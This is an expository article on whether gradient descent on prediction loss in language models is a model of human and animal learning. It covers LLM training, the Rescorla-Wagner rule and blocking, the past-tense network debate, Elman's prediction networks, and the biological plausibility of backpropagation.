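# Loss minimisation by gradient descent as a model of learning in language models

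## How a language model is trained, and what it means to call this a model of learning

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. The program is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetical units whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which start at random values. Nobody writes grammar or facts into the program. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, measure how badly it predicts each next token, and change every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This measure of error is called the prediction loss, and reducing it through repeated small changes is called gradient descent.

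Engineers call this procedure learning. The programs it produces can translate, write code and hold a conversation, so psychologists, linguists and philosophers have asked whether it also helps explain how people learn. They disagree about the evidence, and also because "models learn as people do" can mean several things, some of which could be true while others are false.

### The training loop

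Before training begins, developers convert the text into tokens. Most current open models use some version of byte-pair encoding, whose history *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) recounts. The method usually starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, which in English amount to single characters, and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol, so "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". Developers stop when the vocabulary reaches the size they want, which was about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 and 262,000 for Gemma 3 in 2025. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) gives an average of 4.35 bytes per token in English, a little over four characters, for the tokenizer of the recent model Qwen3.8-27B. A language model receives text that is already divided into tokens, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound.

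Now suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the". The network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary of three, with "table" scored 2, "stove" 1 and "moon" 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(token) = exp(score of token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

That gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The text continues with "stove". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token, which is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. The loss would have been 0 if the model had given "stove" a probability of 1, and 4.6 if it had given it 0.01.

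The gradient is a list with one entry for each adjustable number, stating how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. For the scores it takes a very simple form, which Jacob Jackson derives on his website: the probability the model gave, minus the probability it should have given. The right answer is 1 for "stove" and 0 for the others, so the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Gradient descent moves each score the opposite way. With a step of size 1, the whole calculation looks like this:

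| Token | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| stove (true) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| moon | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. The correction raises or lowers every candidate by a specific amount, including the ones that did not occur, and it shrinks as the prediction improves. A second step would raise "stove" by only 0.449.

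Real training changes the scores only indirectly, by changing the parameters used to calculate them. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error in the scores to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. The same parameters also produce the scores for every other sentence, so a change as large as the one in the table would probably ruin other predictions. Developers therefore average the gradient over many tokens and take far smaller steps.

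*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six openly released models and shows how many steps training takes and how small they are. The team's "7B" model has about nine billion parameters in all and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Each update drew on 19.9 million tokens of text, and the team made 1.1 million updates, for 21.9 trillion tokens in total. The learning rate, the factor that scales each step, peaked at 0.0003, compared with 1 in the worked example. The team used AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses an estimate that a child hears at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. The model's training text is several hundred thousand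 times as long.

A model that spread its probability evenly over 250,624 tokens would have a loss of 12.4. The K2 team set an automatic monitor to send an alert when the loss stayed above 0.95 for five updates in a row, which implies that the loss was normally lower. A loss of 0.95 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.39 for the true token. If the loss rose further and stayed there, the monitor restored a saved copy of the model and training resumed from there, which cannot be done with a child.

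### Stages of training, and use

The loop above is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. It was then trained on another 1.9 trillion in what developers now call mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen text and longer documents.

In post-training, the developers try to shape the model's behaviour. Part of this is still next-token prediction, on demonstrations of the kind of answer they want. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan et al., 2026) describes a typical order for another open model, with demonstrations first, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces something and receives a score for it. The K2 team instead trained five separate copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, on search, office work, tool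 use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged the five sets of parameters into one and trained the merged model on a last round of demonstrations.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compares 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data with 8 trillion of pretraining for SmolLM3, and 45 billion with 5.93 trillion for Olmo 3 7B, under one per cent in both cases. The last round of demonstrations for the largest K2 model was bigger, at 330 billion tokens, or about two per cent of its pretraining. These ratios measure only the quantity of text, not how much post-training changes the model's behaviour.

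Loss minimisation by gradient descent describes only a language model's training. In ordinary use afterwards, the parameters stay fixed. The model can still get better at a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), but the improvement is lost once the prompt is gone. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) emphasises this division in *The New Associationism*, an unpublished draft. The slow adjustment of parameters looks to him like the gradual association-forming of older psychology, while the fast processing in the finished model looks more like reasoning. People don't have separate periods of training and use, since even an ordinary conversation can leave lasting traces in memory. Anyone comparing the two kinds of learner therefore has to say which process in the model is supposed to match which process in the person.

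### Loss, reward and goal

Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a chapter from a technical publisher's book on language models, uses the term "loss/reward function" as if a loss and a reward were the same thing. This common habit does some harm because the two give the learner different information, and neither is a goal.

A loss of the kind in the worked example needs a right answer. The text supplied "stove", and from that alone the program could compute which way to move all three scores. A reward is a score for what the learner did, without any indication of what it should have done instead. If the model writes "table" and a grader gives it zero, the zero doesn't indicate whether "stove" or "moon" would be better, and only further attempts can show which is. Rothschild gives the example of chess, where the raw signal is a win or a loss at the end of a long game, with no indication of which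 moves were good. Developers use gradient descent to raise rewards as well as to lower losses. In either case, the "training objective" is the quantity they have set training up to increase or reduce.

A goal, by contrast, is a property of the trained system: an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards, by different routes in different circumstances. Researchers can test for a goal by changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour changes in a way that still reaches the same outcome. Finding a loss in the training code does not show that the system has a goal. The loss of 1.41 is never an input to the network. It affects how the parameters change during training, and nobody computes it in ordinary use. Fitting a straight line to data also minimises a loss, but the line has no goal. Similarly, the rewards used in training do not show what goal, if any, a system has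 acquired. A pupil whose teacher praises neat handwriting may come to care about handwriting, about praise, or about neither, and we cannot tell which from the teacher's marking scheme.

### Same task, same course, same mechanism

To call gradient descent on prediction loss a model of learning is to claim that it has something in common with learning in people. Language models and people might learn from the same kind of signal (same task), pass through the same stages (same course), or change internally in the same way (same mechanism).

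One objection to the idea that people and language models learn from the same task comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview that Rothschild quotes, he said, "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Supervised learning is learning from examples that come with the right answer attached. Rothschild grants that nature provides no labelled examples, but he replies that a learner who predicts can create them, because the next moment of experience serves as the answer to the last prediction, much as the next token does in pretraining. This seems right, but it only shows that people could learn this way. To show that they do, one would need evidence that people anticipate coming words and that a wrong anticipation changes what they know afterwards. The second is needed because prediction might help listeners keep up with a fast speaker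 without teaching them anything.

Comparing the course of learning in a language model and a child requires following both over time. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) finds "striking parallels" between their trajectories, but some of the studies it cites did not follow models through training. They asked models to write as children of various ages, and the language became more complex as the pretended age went up. Because these studies varied the prompt and not the amount of training, they measured how well a model can imitate a child, not the order in which it learned anything.

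Comparisons that do follow training have mixed results. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that grammatical abstractions appear in distinct stages and in the same order from one training run to the next, with relative clauses appearing late. The match with children's vocabulary learning is poor. By one of the measures in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025), the first words a model acquired included "not", "do", "you" and "have", and the last included "toy", "cow" and "egg", the kind of words English-speaking toddlers tend to say early. Frank compared the shape of vocabulary growth by fitting records from 1,841 children with a curve whose exponent would be 1 if each month of hearing speech added as much evidence as the month before. The children's exponents averaged between 10.6 and 13.3 across five datasets, while those for small models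 trained on speech to children clustered around 1.

Evidence about the mechanism would have to concern what changes inside the learner, which similar learning curves do not show. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call such resemblances correlational and ask for interventions that alter the training data, their order or the architecture, to check whether development changes as the theory predicts. A further question is whether the human brain has any signal that serves the same function as the gradient.

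One of these claims can easily be true without the others. A program that counts which word follows which in a text will lower the prediction loss without gradient descent, so two learners can share a task and have different mechanisms. A shared course of learning is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because almost any learner that accumulates evidence will tend to pick up common things before rare ones. *Humans and transformer LMs* acknowledges that the frequency of constructions might explain the stages it reports. When *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) used models to predict which words a particular child could say, word frequency alone was a slightly better predictor than the models.

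Frank's result is evidence that children and language models follow different courses of learning, but they could still share a mechanism. One of his possible explanations is that children's memory and processing speed improve over those years. A brain that learned by something close to gradient descent might accelerate as the children did if it was maturing at the same time. A single mechanism can also serve different tasks, since networks trained by gradient descent recognise images and play chess as well as predict text.

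Some uses of language models in psychology assume less than this. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes "controlled rearing", a method named after experiments that control what newly hatched chicks see. Researchers choose what goes into the training text and test what the network can still learn. If the network masters a construction that never appeared in its training text, then at least one kind of learner can acquire it from that input, whether or not children learn it that way. Even this modest conclusion depends on the input being comparable to a child's. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that most models in such studies are trained on the same text several times, between three and ten in the work they reviewed, while an infant hears each sentence once.

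Rothschild's claim about mechanism is deliberately abstract. He accepts that the algorithms have no known biological implementation, and leaves open whether brains resemble these networks in detail. He thinks people and networks may share a general procedure of gradual adjustment, driven by error and much the same across subjects. Psychologists had proposed such a procedure for animals well before anyone trained a network on language.

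## Learning from error in animals and in the first language networks, 1960 to 1990

The rule that psychologists proposed for animals already existed in engineering. Widrow and Hoff's *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960) described Adaline, a machine that learned to sort simple patterns. An operator set out a letter such as T on a four-by-four grid of switches, each supplying +1 or −1. Adaline multiplied each of the sixteen signals by an adjustable weight, summed the results, added a seventeenth weight as a constant, and showed the total on a meter. The operator compared the total with the desired answer and turned the knobs for all seventeen weights by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, until the error for that letter was zero. Adjusting for the next letter partly undid this correction, but the errors usually became small after ten to twenty patterns.

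Written as a formula, the rule is:

change in weight = rate × (target − prediction) × input

This rule is gradient descent on the squared error. The loss is half the square of (target − prediction), where the prediction is the sum of each weight times its input. As one weight increases, the loss changes at a rate of −(target − prediction) × input. Changing the weight in proportion to the negative of that rate gives the rule exactly. The gradient for a language model's scores has the same form, since it is the predicted probability minus the target probability.

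Widrow and Hoff also treated prediction as a kind of sorting. They suggested cutting a long record of ones and zeros into strips of 25 digits and sorting the strips by their last digit. A machine that can do this sorting from only the first 24 digits can predict the next digit.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their model of conditioning in 1972. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue such as a tone comes before something that matters to it, such as food or a shock. Rescorla and Wagner gave each cue a strength of association, V, which changes after every trial:

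change in V = rate × (λ − total V of all the cues present)

Here λ is the most conditioning that the outcome can support, and it is zero when the outcome doesn't occur. The equation is the Widrow-Hoff rule if V is the weight, λ is the target, and the input is 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed this out in 1981. In a 1988 passage that Rothschild quotes, Rescorla called the Widrow-Hoff rule "virtually identical" to his own.

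### Blocking

The word "total" is the important part of the formula. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains, Rescorla and Wagner changed an older equation that calculated a separate error for each cue. Largely because of an experiment by the psychologist Leon Kamin, they instead calculated one error from everything the animal could predict on that trial.

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) reports experiments on hungry rats trained to press a bar for food. From time to time Kamin sounded a noise or turned on a light for three minutes and then gave a half-second shock. Rats that had learned to expect the shock stopped pressing during the signal. Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it, so a ratio of 0.50 meant the signal had no effect and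 0 meant the rat had stopped pressing.

One group of rats had 16 pairings of the noise with shock, then eight trials in which the noise and light came on together before the shock. When Kamin turned on the light alone, their median ratio was 0.45. Rats that had only the eight joint trials scored 0.05, almost complete suppression. Rats that had heard the noise 24 times and never seen the light scored 0.44. Eight pairings of light and shock had apparently taught the pretrained rats nothing about the light, an effect known as blocking.

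The rats evidently noticed the light, although Kamin had at first suspected that the noise took up all their attention. Of 153 rats that had already learned about the noise, 106 were less suppressed the first time the light came on with it, and only 17 were more suppressed. When the light signalled that no shock would follow, rats began to use it after a single trial. Kamin was left with the idea that an animal learns about a cue only when the outcome surprises it, though he could not rule out that rats stopped attending to the light once it had proved redundant.

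The Rescorla-Wagner rule expresses this idea mathematically. With a learning rate of 0.3 for both cues and a target of 1, each trial with the noise alone closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap between the noise's strength and the target. After ten trials the gap is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 0.028, so the noise's strength is 0.97. When the light is added, it gains 0.3 × 0.028, which is under 0.01, on their first trial together.

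| Earlier trials with noise alone | Strength of the noise | Light's gain on first joint trial | Light's eventual strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.103 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

The middle row also matches Kamin's results, since blocking was only partial when he ended the noise training early. Blocking stayed complete when he greatly increased the number of joint trials, as the last column suggests.

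The rule even predicts that rewarding an animal can weaken what it has learned. Suppose two cues each have a strength of 1 after separate training. When presented together they predict 2, but the outcome is still worth 1, so each cue should lose 0.3. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment by Rescorla that found such a loss.

Other results do not fit the rule. Animals that have often heard a tone with nothing following it are slower to associate the tone with an outcome later. Under the rule, those early trials should have no effect, because the animals expected no outcome and none came. A response that fades when the outcome stops often returns after a rest, although under the rule the association is gone by then. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* notes that the rule also has no representation of time, and according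 to *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain*, its fixed learning rate prevents it from moving between slow and rapid learning. Blocking is also less secure than textbooks suggest, since *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions researchers who had difficulty reproducing it in rats.

Animals can learn that a tone or a light alone brings food while the two together do not. A model that adds one weight for each cue cannot learn this, because if each cue predicts food, their sum predicts it more strongly. Adaline had the same limitation, and Widrow and Hoff proposed connecting several Adaline units into a network to overcome it.

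### The past-tense dispute

Young children learning English often say "went" correctly, later say "goed", and eventually return to "went". Psychologists call the middle stage over-regularisation. The usual explanation was that the child first memorises "went", then discovers the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that made the same errors without containing an explicit rule. It had 460 input units that coded features of a verb's sound, 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, and a single layer of adjustable connections between them. An error-correcting procedure closely related to Widrow and Hoff's changed the connections. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and after ten passes added 410 more, most of them regular. Just afterwards, the network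 started putting regular endings on irregular verbs it had previously got right, but it recovered over the following passes.

This happens because all the verbs share the same connections. Every regular verb strengthens the connections that produce "-ed", including some that "go" also uses. Only errors on "go" and on verbs that sound like it change those shared connections in the opposite direction. While errors on the regular verbs are large, their effect outweighs that of errors on the exceptions. As the errors on the regular verbs shrink, the network can learn to produce the exceptions correctly again.

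Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988. They argued that the child-like course of learning came from the training schedule, which had cut the share of irregular verbs from 80 per cent to 20 per cent in one step. Children's vocabularies show no such jump when over-regularisation begins. The network also failed on about a third of the regular verbs that were not in its training, and produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because it received only sounds, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. In 1992 Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues reported that over-regularisation was itself uncommon, with children making the error on irregular verbs at a median rate of only 2.5 per cent.

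Some of these faults were specific to the 1986 network. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed this in 2018 with a type of network then common in machine translation. Their network read a verb one sound at a time and produced its past tense the same way. It learned the past tenses of thousands of verbs, handled new regular verbs well, and needed no sudden change in its vocabulary. They also reported that it treated invented verbs similarly to how people do.

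This last result did not hold up well. In 2019, Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only its random starting point, and found that its agreement with human judgements varied considerably from run to run. Even when they pooled the runs, an older rule-based model fitted the human data better. So a network can learn the English past tense, which Pinker and Prince had given reasons to doubt, but the evidence that it generalises as people do remains weak.

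An experiment by Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, partly answers the objection about the schedule. They asked 207 people to learn which of eight drawings of bugs were "good". A rule based on a single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two, the exceptions. For one group, the exceptions made up a quarter of the trials throughout. In the first 48 trials, these people got the exceptions right only 44 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, because they applied the rule to those bugs too. Small networks trained by gradient descent on each person's own sequence of trials did the same. So learners can over-apply the majority pattern without a sudden change in the examples. But neither the people nor the networks began by getting the exceptions right, so the experiment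 doesn't explain why children use "went" correctly at first.

### Elman's network and the missing corrections

Rumelhart and McClelland had to supply the correct past tense of every verb, but the network Jeffrey Elman described in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) needed only sentences. It read one word at a time and predicted the next. After each word, the program copied the activity of the 150 hidden units, the units between input and output, into a separate store. The network received this copy along with the next word, so some trace of the earlier words stayed available.

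Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. He gave each word an arbitrary code, so the codes for "boy" and "girl" were no more alike than those for "boy" and "smash". After training the network, he averaged the activity of the hidden units for each word and grouped the words whose averages were similar. Nouns separated from verbs, and within the nouns, living things separated from objects and people from animals. When he then put a new word, "zog", wherever "man" had appeared, the network treated it much like "man" with no further training.

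Elman gave the network no information about word classes. It learned them because words of the same class tend to be followed by similar words, so representing them similarly improves the predictions. The task was fairly easy because Elman had built his sentences from templates that used the same classes. The experiment shows that prediction can recover word classes when the text contains clear evidence of them, but it does not show whether ordinary speech contains evidence as clear.

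Elman also tried the method on letters, with the spaces between words removed. The error was usually high at the start of a word and fell as the word went on, so a jump in the error marked a likely boundary. An infant listening to continuous speech could in principle use the same clue.

Prediction also offered a solution to an old puzzle about grammar. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of three children and their parents and found that the parents approved or disapproved of what the children said mainly according to whether it was true. When one girl said "He a girl" about her mother, the mother replied "That's right." If a child wrongly concludes that "say me a story" is English, the sentences she hears won't contradict her, because her grammar allows all the correct sentences as well as some incorrect ones. If nobody corrects her, it is hard to see how she could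 find out. Linguists call this the problem of no negative evidence, and many took it as a reason to think children are born with strong constraints on the grammars they will consider.

A learner that predicts the next word gets a correction at every word, and the correction also adjusts the scores of words that did not occur, as with "moon" in the kettle example. Suppose the learner gives "went" a probability of 0.6 and "goed" 0.3 after "Yesterday she", and the speaker says "went". The correction lowers the score for "goed", although nobody has said "goed" or objected to it.

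This answer works best for common words in common settings. If a construction never appears with an uncommon verb, the learner can't easily tell whether English forbids it or the occasion hasn't come up. A low probability doesn't settle the matter, since "The kettle resented Belgium" is grammatical but also very improbable. The learner has to use evidence from other verbs, and it must somehow know which verbs are alike in the relevant way. Defenders of innate constraints say that this knowledge is what needs explaining. The answer applies to children only if they predict words and learn from their mistakes.

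Later research has made the puzzle a little less difficult. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark reported in 2003 that parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in a correct form, more often than they rephrase a correct one. A child who recognised these replies as corrections would have some negative evidence.

### Starting small

In 1993 Elman trained a similar network on longer sentences, in which verbs had to agree with their subjects across relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dog see girl". The network failed when he trained it on the full language from the beginning. It succeeded when he started with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. It also succeeded on the full language when he wiped its memory every few words at first, then less often. He suggested that a child's limited memory might be an advantage, because it keeps the child from taking in complicated sentences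 before learning the simple patterns.

In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained networks on artificial languages similar to Elman's and found that starting with simple sentences gave no benefit and often did harm. The disadvantage grew as they made the languages more like English, for example by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full language partly because its weights started too close to zero.

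Rubruck and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think that both results could be right. They gave another group of people no exceptions at first and then increased the share to half. By the end, 65 per cent of this group were using the rule together with its exceptions, compared with 44 per cent of those who had the same mixture throughout and 19 per cent of those who had the exceptions first. The corresponding figures for the networks were 51, 41 and 29 per cent. These networks, like Elman's, started from very small weights. Such a network learns the most useful feature first and almost stops responding to the others. Those features are then hard to restore, because gradient descent barely corrects connections that carry little activity. Adding exceptions gradually helped to restore them.

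If this is right, an ordered course should help most when the learner has a simple habit to unlearn. Rubruck and colleagues tested this on 1,027 people, who first learned either a rule about one feature or a rule that combined two. An ordered course raised the share who mastered rule and exceptions from 42 to 79 per cent among people who had started with the one-feature rule, and from 51 to 73 per cent among the others. But sorting bugs is very different from learning relative clauses, and Rubruck and colleagues say that ordering examples does not reliably help large networks. Developers of child-scale language models have also tried ordering examples.

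### Whether people learn as gradient descent would

The experiments so far mostly compare outcomes, or at most a few stages of learning. A more direct test is to find a peculiarity of how gradient descent proceeds and look for it in people. *Human learning follows the dynamics of gradient descent* uses the fact that gradient descent at first does not account for how cues overlap.

Suppose, for example, that a strong cue is right 90 per cent of the time, and three weak cues are each right 75 per cent of the time but always agree with each other, so together they are worth no more than one. The mistakes are otherwise unrelated. If cues and answers take the values +1 and −1, the correlation with the answer is 0.8 for the strong cue and 0.5 for each weak one. All the weights start at zero, so on the first step each weight moves in proportion to its cue's correlation with the answer. With a learning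 rate of 0.1, the strong cue gets a weight of 0.08 and the weak cues get 0.05 each, or 0.15 in total, so the learner follows the weak cues when they disagree with the strong one. With further training, the weights settle at about 0.71 for the strong cue and 0.21 for the three weak ones combined, so the learner should switch to following the strong cue in those cases.

In the study, a simple network and human participants learned comparable category-learning tasks with one strong predictor and several weak ones. Early on, the network and half of the participants relied on the weak predictors. Later, the network gave more weight to the strong predictor, and people's preferences shifted in the same direction. A statistical model that infers a learner's hidden state from a series of choices showed similar transitions in the network and the participants.

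This is suggestive, but the title is too strong for a pattern that appeared in half of the participants. Processes other than gradient descent would also produce this pattern. Someone who started by counting how many cues pointed each way, and then noticed that one cue was nearly always right, would make the same switch.

In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) argue that people learn some tasks suddenly, and conclude that "humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks." An average learning curve can be badly misleading here, because if each person discovers a rule suddenly but at a different moment, the average still rises smoothly. They therefore lined up participants' results at the point where each person began to succeed. In a task with a simple rule, accuracy averaged 56 per cent before that point and 97 per cent after it, and most of the change came between two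 successive blocks of six trials. Choosing the point of success after the fact could exaggerate the jump, so they simulated 676 kinds of learner and found almost no distortion.

They had shown that the leading psychological models of the time, which learn by small adjustments, could not reproduce the jump. That does not rule out every form of gradient descent, since networks with several layers can improve very little for a long time and then improve quickly. But small adjustments cannot easily produce a rise from near-chance to near-perfect performance within a few trials, whereas a person who has just thought of the right rule would be expected to improve that fast. People may well have more than one way of learning, and which one they use in an experiment may depend on whether the task has a rule that is easy to put into words.

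Prior knowledge also affects comparisons between people and networks. In *Feature blindness*, a network trained to recognise images relied from the beginning on whichever feature best predicted the answer, while people relied on shape. Adults have spent years learning that shape matters, so this difference does not show that they learn by a different rule. It does make similar results harder to interpret, because a network that starts from random weights lacks the knowledge that adults bring to an experiment.

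### How much of associationism survives

Rothschild argues that if today's AI systems turn out to be good models of human learning, this would partly vindicate associationism, the view that the mind learns by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Associationists proposed the general procedure he has in mind, in which learning is gradual and driven by error. Developers now use a version of it well beyond language. For example, a network can learn to produce pictures by predicting the random noise that developers have added to photographs.

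He also thinks deep learning has refuted the best argument against associationism, which was that an associative mechanism is too weak. He quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why networks of this type could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example.

Rothschild is largely right about structured thinking, although the networks were trained on far more words than any child hears. His claim about learning from a single example is more doubtful. A language model can use a new word correctly after one example in its prompt, but this is in-context learning, which Rothschild does not count as associationist and which does not last beyond the prompt. A person can learn a word from one example and still know it a week later, and it isn't clear that gradual adjustment explains that.

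He also concedes that successful networks depend on structures that no associationist had thought of, such as the one that makes an image network treat every small patch of a picture the same way. He grants that general-purpose networks without such structures do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them. He allows for innate biases about number, space and other agents, because a general learning procedure could build on them.

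These concessions make the view more plausible but harder to test. If a network fails to learn as people do, a defender of the view can always say that the learning procedure was right and the surrounding structure was wrong. Smith and Ell's results are harder to explain this way, because a sudden discovery looks like the result of a different procedure and not just a different structure.

The historical parallel also has a gap, because the rule that Rescorla found virtually identical to his own model was for a single layer of connections. A rat experiences the shock or its absence, and the rule needs no other target. The hidden units in Elman's network had no targets, because nothing in a sentence indicates what their activity should have been. Elman used backpropagation to calculate their share of the error, and conditioning experiments give no evidence that an animal's brain can do the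 same.

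## Backpropagation and change in the brain, from 1986

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, when Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used it to train networks with hidden units. Neuroscientists doubted almost from the start that a brain could carry out the same calculation.

### What backpropagation needs

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. A very small network can represent this, with an input unit for the sight of the river connected to one hidden unit, which connects to two output units, one for the sound and one for the smell. Suppose all three connections have a strength of 1. The sight of the river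 then produces an activity of 1 in every unit, but the sound unit's activity should have been 0.

The errors of the two outputs, target minus prediction, are −1 for the sound and 0 for the smell. The hidden unit has no target, so backpropagation calculates its error from theirs:

error of hidden unit = sum over outputs of (error of output × strength of the connection to it)

Here that is (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = −1. Each connection then changes by the learning rate, times the error of the unit it leads to, times the activity of the unit it comes from. This is the Widrow-Hoff rule with a calculated error in place of a measured one. In a network with more layers, the program repeats the calculation backwards, one layer at a time, and allows for how strongly each unit responds to a small change in its input.

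A brain that learned by backpropagation would have to deliver a separate error to every neuron. On its way back, each error would have to be multiplied by the strength of the connection that had carried the signal forward. The neurons would also need to keep a record of their earlier activity until the error arrived, while new sights and sounds kept coming in.

Stephen Grossberg objected in 1987 to the use of the forward strengths, which he called the problem of weight transport. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, explain the difficulty. A neuron sends signals down its axon to synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons, and the strength of each connection depends on what is at the far end. To compute its own error, the neuron would need information about the strength of each of those synapses.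 Francis Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, raised a similar concern that information would have to travel rapidly backwards along the axon. Chemical signals do travel that way, but far too slowly. The brain also has many connections running back from later areas to earlier ones, but neuroscientists don't believe that their strengths precisely match those of the forward connections.

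A simpler scheme would send the same signal to every neuron. Dopamine, for example, reaches large groups of neurons at once and could mark an action as better or worse than expected. But a shared signal makes it hard to determine whether a particular neuron's activity helped, because the activity of all the others affected the result too. This problem gets worse as the network grows, which slows learning. Whether neurons receive their own error signals therefore matters a lot for the comparison with language models, which have billions of parameters to adjust.

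### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward connections do not need to match the forward ones. They sent the errors back through separate connections with fixed, random strengths and adjusted only the forward connections. They called this feedback alignment.

For a step to reduce the loss, the signal reaching the hidden units only has to be within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send. At the start of training the random signal was at about 90 degrees and therefore close to useless. It improved because the forward connections gradually came to resemble the backward ones. A single path from input to hidden unit to output shows why. Let b be the strength of the backward connection and e the error at the output. The error changes the connection into the hidden unit in proportion to b × e, which shifts the hidden unit's activity in the same proportion. The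 forward connection out of the hidden unit then changes in proportion to the error times that activity, so its change includes a term proportional to b × e × e. As long as the error keeps the same sign, e × e is positive, and this term pushes the forward connection towards the sign of b.

Lillicrap and colleagues tested the method on recognising handwritten digits. The network misclassified 2.1 per cent of new digits, compared with 2.4 per cent for backpropagation. When they removed half of the forward and half of the backward connections at random, the error rate was still only 2.4 per cent. A larger network, with three hidden layers of 1,500 noisy, on-or-off units and signals running in both directions at once, reached 1.8 per cent.

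Handwritten digits are an easy test, though. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* notes that performance declines as networks get deeper, and in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Grossberg's objection is weaker than it looked, since hidden units can learn without exact symmetry. But nobody has shown that random feedback could train anything like a modern language model. The method also assumes that the brain can calculate an error at the output and deliver it without disturbing the activity that the error is meant to correct.

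### Letting the feedback change the activity

Predictive-coding networks, which neuroscientists first used to describe vision, do not separate the two. Some of their units represent things, and others represent the difference between a unit's activity and what its neighbours predict for it. During learning, the program fixes the input and the correct output and lets the activity in between settle until the total squared error is as small as possible. It then adjusts each connection according to the activity and error at its two ends.

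Researchers at first valued these networks because they could approximate backpropagation. If the connections change before the activity has moved far from where it started, the changes are the same as backpropagation's. In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and others proposed more generally that feedback connections in the brain might alter neurons' activity, and that each neuron could use the difference between its activity with and without feedback as an approximate error. The brain would then not need a separate channel that carries only errors.

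Song and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to keep the change in activity small. In their alternative, prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have after learning and then adjusts its connections to produce it. In the bear's network, with all connection strengths at 1, the hidden unit would need an activity of 1 to match the sight of the river, 0 to match the missing sound, and 1 to match the smell. It settles at the average, two thirds. This is too low for the smell, leaving an error of +1/3 there, so the network strengthens the connection to the smell while weakening the other two.

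Backpropagation weakens the connection into the hidden unit, which the smell also depends on, and leaves the connection to the smell unchanged. The table shows the results of a single step of each method, with a learning rate of 0.2 for backpropagation and about 0.51 for prospective configuration. The second rate was chosen so that the expectation of sound falls by the same amount in both.

| | Expected sound (should be 0) | Expected smell (should be 1) |
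|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.64 | 0.92 |

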